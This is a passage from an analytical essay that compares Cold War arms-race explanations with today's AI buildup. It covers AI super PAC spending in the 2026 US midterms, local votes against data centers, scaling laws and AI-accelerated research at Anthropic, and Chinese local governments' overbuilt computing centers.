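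This competition among states adds less to the national total than one would expect from its cost. A tax break adds to American computing power only if the company would otherwise have built less or built abroad, not if it just moves a data center from Ohio to Texas. Tax breaks also create few permanent jobs. Virginia's legislative auditors reported in 2024 that a typical data center employed about 1,500 people at the height of construction, but only about 50 once running.

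The bomber plants that Kurth studied employed thousands of people for decades, and those workers and their families had a strong reason to vote against anyone who threatened the next contract. A finished data center has no comparable group of voters to defend it, and its neighbors live with the noise and the power lines, although local governments can come to rely on the property tax it pays.

### AI money in the 2026 midterms

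Technology investors and AI companies tried to make up for this lack of voters with campaign money, mostly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with a candidate. Super PACs focused on AI spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a count by the writer Molly White that Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. That is about as much as the four largest builders of data centers plan to spend every hour of 2026.

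The money came from two networks, Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future favors light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife were also among its largest donors. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

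Leading the Future and Public First fought hardest over a Democratic primary in New York City. Alex Bores, a member of the state assembly, had helped write New York's RAISE Act, which requires developers of the most advanced AI to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

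After that the industry became more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found from campaign finance records that by late October only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive seat was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

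Both presidential candidates in 1960 wanted to be seen as supporters of a buildup, but in South Carolina the nickname was an insult. Leading the Future's first attacks on Bores criticized his past work at Palantir, which sold software to the immigration authorities, and did not accuse him of weakness toward China. Groups that spend millions on advertising usually test their messages, so this suggests that Leading the Future did not expect a warning about Chinese AI to move many voters in a Manhattan primary.

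White (2026) argues in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that super PACs from the two industries won every race in which their candidates were already certain to win, while most of their money in competitive races backed losers. The defeats are an imperfect test of public opinion about AI, because Democrats won control of Congress and most of the Republicans the AI groups supported would probably have struggled in such a year anyway. The networks also campaigned mainly on regulation, and neither asked voters to approve more government spending on AI.

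### Who makes the rules

The main federal goal of Leading the Future has been difficult to achieve. In November 2025, four months after the Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws, Republicans revived the idea (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). NOTUS reported that this attempt also failed, because members of both parties opposed it. A president cannot repeal state laws himself, but that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money.

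In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted a bill that would override state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move against these laws since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

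Supporters of a national standard reasonably argue that a small company may struggle with the cost of following fifty sets of rules. Opponents reply that Congress has passed no general AI law, so overriding state laws could leave no rules in place. The dispute also divides Republicans. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency. He refused, criticized AI super PACs while campaigning for the state senate, and won.

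The outcome will probably have a modest effect on how much companies build. Publishing a safety plan costs very little compared with building a data center, and private investment grew rapidly while states were passing these laws. Land and electricity limit construction more, and states and towns would still make most decisions about both under a federal law about AI models.

### Voters against data centers

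On November 3, 2026, voters favored limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot contests (Bonatesta, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures*, 2026). They approved five complete bans, three of them in Ohio, and twelve partial ones. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement to review certain large developments. Ruddock reports that all ten Ohio cities and villages that voted on charter changes to restrict the largest data centers approved them.

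These votes took place where people had already organized against data centers, so they do not represent the whole country. But they are more informative than most opinion polls, because the voters gave up possible tax revenue. In a spring 2025 Gallup survey, about four in five Americans thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and about the same proportion wanted AI safety rules even if the rules slowed development. People can evidently support staying ahead of China and still oppose the means of doing it, particularly when the building site is nearby.

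Electricity prices were a common complaint in the campaigns of 2026, along with pollution and the loss of local control. When a data center needs more power than the grid can supply, the utility must pay for new plants and lines, and regulators decide how much of the cost to pass on to households. PJM, which runs the grid for all or part of 13 eastern states, charges for keeping enough power plants available. Its independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of one year's charges, nearly two-thirds of the total, to demand from data centers. But large new customers do not always raise prices. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that from 2019 to 2024, states where demand grew quickly tended to have smaller price increases, because more customers were sharing the fixed cost of the grid. Growing demand has this effect only while the grid has spare capacity.

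Jobs usually help a military program survive, and shipyard workers in 1909 had no reason to fear that a battleship would replace them. But fear of losing jobs has become another reason to oppose AI. In the summer, the Ohio public radio station WYSU (2026) carried a report describing growing unease about AI's effect on employment and energy bills.

When one Ohio village bans data centers, the developer mostly goes to another village. Statewide decisions could do more to slow the buildup, because companies are already short of sites with enough power. In Georgia, where much of the construction is taking place, Democrats won control of the state's electricity regulator for the first time since 1996, after campaigns in which utility bills were a leading issue. The state's next governor, Keisha Lance Bottoms, has called for a pause in data center construction. In Texas, Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa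 urged her predecessor to halt projects until the legislature could pass restrictions. Both take office in January 2027 and will have to weigh the complaints about electricity against the construction jobs and tax revenue that led their states to recruit the companies.

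## Technology that advances by its own momentum

In Barry Buzan's third model, the technological imperative, ordinary civilian progress is enough to make weapons obsolete, so an arms buildup does not depend on officers, contractors or politicians gaining from it. A government therefore has to keep up with advancing technology as well as with its rivals. Two rivals could agree to stop building ships, but no agreement between them could halt technological progress in general.

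Buzan also pointed to permanent research establishments. Before the Second World War, governments mostly expanded weapons research in wartime and cut it back afterward, but the major powers kept their laboratories after 1945. A modern weapon can take ten years or more to develop, so engineers start on its replacement before it enters service. They know its faults better than anyone and have to assume that a rival's engineers will find them. When their work succeeds, it makes the earlier weapon obsolete. On this view, as Reppy (1990) summarizes it in *The Technological Imperative in Strategic Thought*, technological change keeps upsetting attempts to reach a stable balance, including stable nuclear deterrence.

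### Several warheads on one missile

The usual test case is the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV, which James Kurth could not easily explain by contracts. A missile with MIRVs carries a small powered stage, called a bus, on top of the main rocket. The bus releases one warhead, changes its speed and direction slightly, and releases the next, so a single missile can hit several targets far apart.

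Suppose each warhead has a 60 percent chance of destroying an enemy missile in its silo. An attacker that fires 100 single-warhead missiles destroys about 60, so it uses up more missiles than it destroys. If each missile carries three warheads aimed at different silos (MIRVs), 100 missiles destroy about 180. MIRVs also help against a missile defense. A defender with 100 interceptors can stop at most 100 warheads, so 34 missiles with three warheads each are enough to use up all the interceptors.

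Herbert York, who had run the Pentagon's research under President Eisenhower, traced the bus, the part of a missile that releases warheads toward separate targets, to the space program. By the early 1960s American engineers were building upper stages that could restart in space and drop several satellites into different orbits. The same technique could be used to release warheads. York saw this as a case of technology leading policy.

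Ted Greenwood's *Making the MIRV* (1975) found a wider group of promoters, who wanted the weapon for different reasons. Engineers in the Pentagon and at its contractors thought it was a good solution to a hard problem. The Navy wanted to be sure its warheads could reach defended cities, and Air Force planners wanted to cover a growing list of Soviet targets. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara could use it to justify refusing the Air Force more missiles. The Minuteman force stayed at 1,000 missiles, but 550 of them eventually carried three warheads each, which raised the force's total to 2,100 warheads.

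The main public justification for MIRVs was Soviet missile defense. The Soviet Union was building interceptors around Moscow, and American analysts feared that a second system, near Tallinn, was the start of a nationwide defense. The Tallinn system turned out to be designed to shoot down aircraft. In 1972, two years after the first MIRVs entered service, the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each side 200 interceptors. They cut the limit to 100 in 1974, and the Soviet Union had only 64 around Moscow. By the late 1970s, American Minuteman and Poseidon missiles could together carry roughly 7,000 warheads.

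The MIRV program survived because its supporters had other uses for it. In *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs* (2016), edited by Krepon, Wheeler and Mason, Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long argue that successive administrations feared that without MIRVs the nuclear balance would appear to favor Moscow, which would worry allies and invite coercion. Officials also wanted to be able to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos. In the same book, Alexey Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin attribute the Soviet MIRVs chiefly to a desire for parity with the United States, an ordinary action-reaction motive.

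This history could support the momentum argument, because the United States kept MIRV after the reason given for it no longer applied, and justified it in new ways. But officials had reviewed MIRV repeatedly between 1962 and 1966 and changed the program as they went, which is hard to reconcile with York's account of a technology that nobody really decided on. The space program explains why the United States could build MIRVs by 1970, but not why it kept them after 1972.

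China's history also suggests that the process is not automatic. In 1981 China put three satellites into orbit with one rocket, but the Pentagon did not report multiple warheads on a Chinese missile until 2015. The United States took ten years to go from its first double satellite launch to deployed MIRVs. Part of China's delay was technical, since it did not have small enough warheads until the 1990s. In the volume edited by Krepon and colleagues, Jeffrey Lewis attributes China's relaxed program more to a wish to show technical mastery than to plans for attacking silos. India fits Buzan's model better. Rajesh Basrur and Jaganath Sankaran expected it to deploy MIRVs largely because of "technological momentum" and politicians' deference to defense scientists, although they named China's modernization as the main external cause. India tested a missile with MIRVs in March 2024.

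### A path that looks natural

Solly Zuckerman, the chief scientific adviser to Britain's defense ministry in the early 1960s, blamed the arms race on scientists in weapons laboratories, who he said thought of a new warhead first and left the generals to find a need for it. But governments hired those scientists to think of new warheads, so technology that seems to advance by itself may do so because somebody approved a budget for it years earlier.

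The sociologist Donald MacKenzie made a deeper version of this objection in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), which traces the guidance systems of nuclear missiles through several generations. The first Minuteman missiles typically landed a mile or more from their targets, and the MX missile of the 1980s landed within about 100 meters. MacKenzie attributed the improvement not to natural progress but to particular laboratories, military services and companies that wanted accuracy and kept paying for it, and to doctrines that favored it. Engineers expected guidance to improve, so they proposed improvements. Officials expected the same, and assumed the Soviets did too, so they funded the work. The resulting gains confirmed everyone's belief in the trend.

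He could point to airliners, which also used inertial navigation, a technology that works out position from measurements of acceleration. Once the error had fallen to about a mile for each hour of flight, airlines had little reason to pay for greater accuracy, so manufacturers competed on cost and reliability instead, while the military kept buying more accurate systems.

The history of American bombers also supports his argument. The B-52 flew slower than sound, the B-58 flew at twice the speed of sound, and the B-70, still being planned in 1960, was meant to reach three times the speed of sound. But Eisenhower and McNamara declined to buy the B-70, and later bombers were slower. The version of the B-1 that the Air Force eventually bought barely exceeded the speed of sound, and the B-2 does not reach it.

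Buzan can fairly answer that the B-70 bomber lost support largely because anti-aircraft and ballistic missiles had advanced. MacKenzie's argument is therefore stronger against the idea that any particular line of development is inevitable than against the claim that some advance will keep making old weapons obsolete. Even a trend that depends on shared expectations can constrain each country, because a government that stops believing in it still faces others that are funding it.

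### Scaling laws as a forecast and a budget

Much of AI's development seems to fit Buzan's argument. The chips used to train AI models descend from graphics processors for video games, and Google researchers developed the transformer, the design behind most language models, while working on machine translation. Armed forces in both countries now buy or adapt commercial models. Gloria Shkurti Özdemir, whose study covered Project Maven, considers technology the main driver. But the rapid progress of language models since 2020 has also depended on an explicit forecast, of the kind MacKenzie studied.

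A scaling law is a formula that predicts how an AI model's performance will improve with more computing power and data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early version, for language models. They measured loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, and found that it fell smoothly as they increased the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. For computing power, the relationship was roughly

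L(C) = L(1) × C^(−0.05)

where C is computing power as a multiple of some starting amount, L(1) is the loss at that amount and L(C) is the loss after the increase. The other inputs have to grow as well, or they hold the model back.

| Computing power | Loss, relative to the start | Cost if the first model cost $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | $10 million |
| 10 | 0.89 | $100 million |
| 100 | 0.79 | $1 billion |
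| 1,000 | 0.71 | $10 billion |

Each tenfold increase in spending (at constant prices) reduces a model's loss by about 11 percent. Modest reductions in loss have often come with useful new abilities. A laboratory could therefore test this relationship on cheap models and show investors what a model a hundred times larger would probably achieve, which is better evidence than most engineers have had when asking for a billion dollars.

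The formula predicts what will happen if someone buys the computing power, but not whether anyone will. The forecast helped attract money for larger models, and their success made the forecast more credible. Chipmakers designed their products for this kind of training, which made other approaches to AI comparatively expensive to try. The semiconductor industry had done something similar with Moore's law, the expectation that the number of components on a chip would double every couple of years. Companies wrote it into shared plans and organized their research to meet it.

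However, if larger models had stopped improving in 2021, belief in the scaling law would not have raised their scores. Researchers also corrected the law. Kaplan's version implied that developers should train very large models on relatively little data. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with a quarter as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as their earlier Gopher, but on over four times as much text. Chinchilla used about the same computing power and performed better. Companies had therefore followed a partly mistaken forecast for two years. Performance did improve regularly with scale, but organizations chose which version of the scaling law to fund.

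Revenue from customers now funds some of the investment that once depended on the forecast. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eight times in the part of 2026 he covers. Companies use this revenue to buy more computing power, which helps them build better models to sell. This cycle would continue without any rival state, but it is as much commercial as technological and would weaken if customers lost interest.

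### When AI does the research

AI models do some of the work of building their successors, unlike the missiles that Buzan's laboratories designed and then made obsolete. The evidence that this matters is recent. In a 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on their tasks when they could use AI. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) found that newer models seemed to be speeding programmers up, although the trial method had become unreliable, partly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI.

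The best outside evidence about a leading laboratory is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Using an index that combines scores on many tests, they found that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate of the previous year and a half, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

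Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that researchers must have become much more than twice as productive. Suppose half of a laboratory's progress comes from better algorithms and half from more training computing. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If finding better algorithms depends equally on researchers and on computing for experiments, and the computing stays the same, the researchers have to become nine times as productive, because the square root of nine is three. Cotra's range for this step is roughly four to nine times. She raises her estimate to about ten because the easiest ideas are found first, so researchers need ever more help just to maintain the new pace. Anthropic's staff informally reported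 a figure of about twelve.

If this continues, it strengthens technological momentum in two ways. Each model shortens the time until a better one replaces it, so the standard that everyone else has to meet rises faster. Pausing also leaves a developer further behind. If progress is twice as fast as before, a developer that pauses for six months while its competitors carry on falls behind by what used to be a year's progress. The same would apply to an army that depends on that developer's models.

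Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative to avoid helping other developers. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. The index also covers well-specified tasks, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But the analysis of bottlenecks is also redacted. Mowshowitz regrets this in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), though he finds the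 overall result unsurprising.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80 percent. He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power for experiments, which is separate from the computing that trains the final model. In the model he uses, progress in software is proportional to

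(research labor)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

If AI triples the productivity of a company's researchers and nothing else changes, progress becomes about 1.8 times as fast. If the company also triples its computing for experiments, progress becomes three times as fast. When Tadepalli counts the extra computing separately, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. His figure is an estimate that assumes Anthropic did what its incentives suggest. If he is right, much of the apparent momentum depends on executives continuing to approve large purchases of computing, and a government could slow it by limiting those purchases.

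### Telling momentum from choice

Rapid progress is poor evidence of momentum, because a well-funded program chosen freely would also progress rapidly. A better test would be for a laboratory to keep its staff and its computing for experiments and training constant for six months. If its models kept improving at the recent, faster rate, the technology would be advancing by its own momentum in a fairly strong sense. If progress fell back toward the earlier rate, spending decisions would matter more. Anthropic's internal records may already contain natural experiments of this kind, such as weeks when a team had less computing than it wanted.

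Another test is what happens when one developer declines to build a capability. If others reach it independently within a few months, the refusal changes little, as Buzan would predict. Countries without a serious military rival also offer evidence. Neutral Switzerland released its own language model in September 2025, built by public universities on a public supercomputer. The project was tiny compared with those of the American companies, but it shows that a general technology can attract countries without such a rival. Momentum seems to explain why many countries want some AI better than it explains why the United States and China spend so much on it.

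Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed an early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. Such thresholds make sense only if a company can still choose what to do after crossing one.

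A government can give up a whole class of weapons even as the technology behind them advances. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program, just before genetic engineering transformed civilian biology. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its own program, but the United States did not go back to making germ weapons, even after defectors revealed the Soviet work. Nixon's decision was easier than a similar one about AI would be, because germ weapons added little to the security of a country with thousands of nuclear warheads and no company was earning billions of dollars from them.

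## Central plans and local government competition in China

Barry Buzan warned that scholars had drawn the domestic-structure explanation mainly from the American case, and that it would take other forms under other political systems. His example was the Soviet Union, which had no independent arms lobby because the state owned the factories and no company could finance a candidate. The military and the government still had interlocking interests. Dmitry Ustinov took charge of Soviet arms production in 1941, supervised the industry for most of the next 35 years, and then became head of the defense ministry, which bought the industry's weapons.

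Like the Soviet Union, China has a ruling party that voters cannot remove, but its government is much less centralized. Provinces, cities and counties account for about 85 percent of public spending and compete with each other for investment. Much of the domestic pressure behind Chinese state spending on AI seems to come from this competition rather than from arms makers or generals.

### How a national priority reaches the counties

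AI has been a national priority since a 2017 plan, and the central government reaffirms this in documents that lower officials have to act on. In August 2025, China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), sent its "AI Plus" plan to every province and ministry and told them to adapt it to local conditions. Ministries followed with versions for their own industries. In the manufacturing version, they promised to select 1,000 model companies, according to CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*.

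Provinces and cities write their own matching plans. A research institute at the Chinese business news group Yicai counted the industries that cities named in their latest five-year plans, and Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026) gives some of the results. China has 293 cities at this level of government.

| Industry | Cities that named it |
|---|---|
| Low-altitude economy (drones, air taxis and light aircraft) | 257 |
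| High-end equipment | 217 |
| New materials | 212 |
| Artificial intelligence | 119 |
| Chips | 113 |
| Digital economy | 92 |

AI ranked only fourteenth on the full list. More than twice as many cities chose the low-altitude economy as chose AI, though it matters far less to the rivalry with the United States. Chinese cities evidently crowd into an industry once the central government approves of it, whether or not there is a foreign threat.

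The usual explanation for competition among local governments is the way the party promotes officials. Mayors and county party secretaries answer to superiors one level up, who compare them with their counterparts in neighboring areas. The economist Zhou Li'an calls this a promotion tournament. In 2005 he and Hongbin Li found that provincial leaders were more likely to rise if their economies grew faster. Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu disputed this in 2012. They found that economic growth did not help members of the party's Central Committee advance, but personal ties to top leaders and success in collecting revenue did. Pierre Landry and colleagues later found that economic performance counts for more at lower levels of government. The tournament therefore explains what counties and cities build better than it explains who reaches the Politburo.

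Computing centers suit ambitious local officials. Construction adds to local output in the year it happens, whether or not anyone later uses the building, and the official has often moved to another post before the losses appear. Huxiu's columnist adds that the results are easy to report. An official can count the money invested, the racks installed and the petaflops (a measure of computing speed), and can hold an opening ceremony. Superiors do not score officials on reliability or the cost of running a model, which matter to the companies that might rent the machines. Copying neighboring cities is also fairly safe, because an official whose center stands empty does not look unusually incompetent if every other city's center is empty too.

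### Where the money comes from

Local governments can invest through government guidance funds, which the national planning agency introduced in 2005. By the end of 2021, China had more than 1,800 of them, with a combined fundraising target of 10.18 trillion yuan ($1.52 trillion), though funds often raise less than their targets.

The funds commonly come with local investment requirements. For example, a city that puts 200 million yuan into a billion-yuan fund might require the manager to invest 1.5 times its contribution, or 300 million yuan, in local companies, even if better ones are two hours away. When dozens of cities set the same condition, each needs its own AI company for the fund to invest in.

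Guidance funds spread partly because of a fiscal reform that had nothing to do with technology or the United States. Cheng, Xu and Yang (2026), in *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China*, found that government venture investment grew rapidly from 2014, and they attribute the growth to a reform of China's Budget Law. The reform restricted local borrowing, so officials who wanted to support industry needed another way to do it. By 2023 state-backed investors were supplying 41 percent of the money in yuan venture funds, up from 20 percent in 2014, according to an investor quoted in KrASIA's *Beneath the bureaucracy*.

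Local government funds may invest well. Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) found in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* that government funds invested in more places than private funds and chose companies with weaker early signs of success, yet those companies then grew faster than those private funds chose. Private investors often invested in a company after the government had, especially when the company's home city had backed it. Local officials may have known something about these companies that investors in Beijing did not. But a city that owns part of a company can also give it contracts, which would raise its growth without making it a better company.

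State banks also provide finance. In January 2025 Bank of China promised at least 1 trillion yuan over five years for AI companies and their suppliers. In *Chine. Des centres de données vides*, the commentator Ferrario (2026) argues that Chinese lenders follow political priorities rather than expected returns, so construction continues where demand is lacking. In his view, households and small businesses bear most of the cost.

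Nobody publishes a total for Chinese state investment in AI, and the available estimates measure different things. A Reuters investigation, carried by Malay Mail (2025), added up government purchases for computing centers. SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a Stanford summary of research by Beraja and colleagues, covers venture funds. Bank of America analysts forecast total government-led AI investment for 2025.

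| What the estimate covers | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Government purchases for computing centers (Malay Mail) | 2024 | 24.7 billion yuan, or about $3.4 billion |
| Government venture investment in AI-related companies (SCCEI) | One decade | About $210 billion, or $21 billion a year |
| All government-led AI investment (Bank of America) | 2025 | Up to 400 billion yuan, or about $56 billion |

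The largest figure probably includes much of the other two, so adding them up would be a mistake. The middle figure is 23 percent of the $912 billion that government venture funds invested in all industries. That money went to 1.4 million companies, an average of about $150,000 each, so the researchers must have defined AI-related companies very broadly. The purchases in the first row don't include centers that local governments financed through companies they own.

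Even the highest estimate is less than half of the 932 billion yuan that Rhodium Group expects 13 listed Chinese companies to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026. State and private money are also hard to separate. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that state-owned telecommunications companies still own a third of China's data center capacity.

### The computing centers

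In February 2022 the central government approved "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a project to process data from the crowded east in western regions where land and electricity are cheap. Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* describes how regional governments such as Inner Mongolia's issued matching policies. Western regions had their own reasons to want data centers, which use a lot of electricity. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that the main clusters are in places that waste the most wind and solar power for lack of customers.

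The central government's data center plan for 2021 to 2023 called for about 20 percent more server racks a year and average utilization above 60 percent, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*. Local governments did much better on the growth target than on the utilization target.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, local governments turned to building centers filled with AI chips. China had planned 50 of these by 2025, but Data Center Knowledge's *China’s Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* cites an early estimate that 70 were already under construction. The research firm IDC counted more than 200 projects in 81 cities between 2022 and 2024, according to Xataka On's *The AI Infrastructure Boom Is Starting to Crack*. AIwire (2025) reports that more than 500 centers had been announced by 2024. Dong'e, a county in Shandong best known for a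 traditional medicine made from donkey hide, planned a 1.5 billion yuan center.

Government purchases for computing centers rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024, according to a Reuters count published in Malay Mail. Purchases in roughly the first half of 2025 came to another 12.4 billion, most of it in Xinjiang. A project manager at a server supplier told Reuters that builders expected the government and state-owned companies to be their customers and gave little thought to the market. Governments and developers canceled 11 computing center projects in 2023 and more than 100 over the next year and a half.

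By June 2026, China had more than 500 AI computing centers in use and nearly 400 more under construction or planned, according to official figures reported by Huxiu. Most estimates suggest that customer use of these centers is low.

| Estimate | What it covers | Share in use |
|---|---|---|
| Four industry sources (Malay Mail) | Computing centers, 2025 | 20–30% |
| Inspur, a server maker (Huxiu) | AI computing centers, average | About 30% |
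| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (Huxiu) | Available hours of AI chip time, 2025 | 36.8% |

A more dramatic figure, that 80 percent of Chinese data centers may be idle, spread in 2026 after JPMorgan repeated it in a report. Another Huxiu column, from July 2026, criticizes the figure for combining AI centers with ordinary data centers and supercomputers. People in the industry also mean at least five different things by "utilization rate". It can mean how many racks contain equipment, how many machines are switched on, how hard the chips are working, how much of that work goes into training a model rather than waiting or recovering from faults, or how much of the capacity earns money.

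A center's reported utilization can vary severalfold depending on the measure. The same column describes a center in western China where servers filled less than half of the racks and ran at less than 30 percent of their capacity. At exactly 50 and 30 percent, the center would be using 15 percent of the capacity the building could hold, and its manager could truthfully report any of the three figures. Running the center cost more than 30 million yuan a year.

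The official utilization rate of 36.8 percent probably leaves out most of the chips in private companies' own data centers. It comes from 1.4 billion hours of chip time used out of 3.8 billion available, and 3.8 billion hours is equivalent to about 430,000 chips running all year. Huxiu estimates Chinese demand for domestic AI chips in 2026 alone at 4.2 million or more. The chips in private data centers are much busier. Alibaba's chief executive says that hardly a single AI chip in the company's cloud servers is idle.

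Everlyn and colleagues mapped more than 1,000 Chinese facilities and found high vacancy alongside a shortage of AI capacity. They reject the idea that "China is empty". Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, attributes this mix of vacancy and shortage to incompatible software and poor matching of supply with demand. Many local governments bought chips for training large models just as most customers decided to rent or adapt existing models, which requires capacity closer to users.

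American export controls caused some of the idleness by leading local centers to buy more Chinese chips. According to the July column, these chips can run AI models but lack the mature software tools that Nvidia's customers are used to. A company may prefer to wait for Nvidia chips, or rent them abroad, even when a local center offers machines cheaply. An empty center is therefore not always evidence that local officials built too much, since some built roughly the right amount but bought equipment that customers did not want.

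The empty centers may also find customers later. Sixth Tone mentions a new center in Zhengzhou that reportedly gave local companies vouchers for free computing, and suggests that idle capacity could support industries from manufacturing to video games. Later use is more plausible for the buildings and power connections than for the chips, which lose most of their value within several years.

### Xi's complaint

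In July 2025 President Xi Jinping criticized the crowding at a meeting on urban development. He said officials' new projects were always "the same few things", namely AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles, and asked, "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" The *People's Daily* printed the remarks on its front page. Free Malaysia Today's *Xi questions local officials on EV, AI plans in rare rebuke* (2025) calls the bluntness unusual, because state media normally publish his more formal comments. It links the rebuke to falling prices at home and trade disputes abroad, both of which excess factories worsen.

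The national planning agency had already begun to intervene by reviewing data centers across the country, scrutinizing projects planned after March 20, 2025 more closely, and banning local governments from taking part in small ones. It also wanted developers to show that they had a buyer for the computing power and could meet a minimum rate of use, according to Malay Mail. The industry ministry worked with the state telecommunications companies on a network to sell surplus capacity from many centers. This is technically difficult because the centers' chips need different software and many centers are too far from their users to respond quickly.

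These measures may have stopped the worst projects, but they did not end the competition. In July 2026 officials in Dongguan announced a 100 billion yuan ($14.7 billion) data and computing park on a barren island. Chen (2026), in *Backlash vs boom*, describes this project and a 5 billion yuan center in the little-known county of Jiashan, and contrasts Chinese officials' enthusiasm with local opposition in the United States. Guizhou, a poor province with heavy debts, is also still building data centers. In *China's AI ambitions hum in Guizhou's hills* (The Straits Times, 2026), researchers say that data centers bring limited economic benefits to such places.

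Xi's own government was partly responsible. Five weeks after his complaint, the State Council told every province to carry out AI Plus. It asked them to consider local conditions, but a provincial leader could reasonably conclude that having no AI projects was riskier than having too many.

### The reasons in the plans

AI Plus was mainly a plan to increase the use of AI, which may help fill spare capacity in the computing centers. The State Council wanted new smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The plan, which named no rival country, set out 17 groups of measures in six fields: science, industry, consumption, daily life, governance and international cooperation.

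Productivity was the most common aim in the document, with measures for factories, farms, shops and offices. Several other measures addressed the aging of the population. China's working-age population has been shrinking for more than a decade, and the State Council wanted AI to do jobs that employers struggle to fill and to help care for the elderly. Some measures were openly about social control, with officials expected to use AI for early warnings about public security and to identify online information more precisely. The party's legitimacy is a less explicit motive, but the State Council promised that everyone would share in the benefits and linked its 2035 target to "socialist modernization", the goal by which the party asks people to judge its rule.

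Rivalry is more prominent in the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, which the legislature passed in March 2026. The draft mentioned AI more than 50 times, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence*. Planners called rivalry between major countries "more intricate and intense than ever" in the opening chapter, as translated in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. A page later, they listed weak demand, a changing population and local government debt among China's domestic problems.

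The planners promised "unconventional measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in chips, basic software and a few other technologies. For computing centers they wanted orderly development, lower costs for small companies and better matching of supply with demand, although they also wanted hardware and software under Chinese control. They warned against "overly future-oriented construction" in government investment generally, and planned a list of what local governments may and may not do to attract companies. The leadership therefore seems ready to accept a good deal of waste in chips, where American controls hurt most, and much less in local computing centers. These differences in wording are better evidence of its priorities than a count of how often each aim appears, because, as CSET says of the party proposal behind the plan, such documents are long lists of often unrelated priorities.

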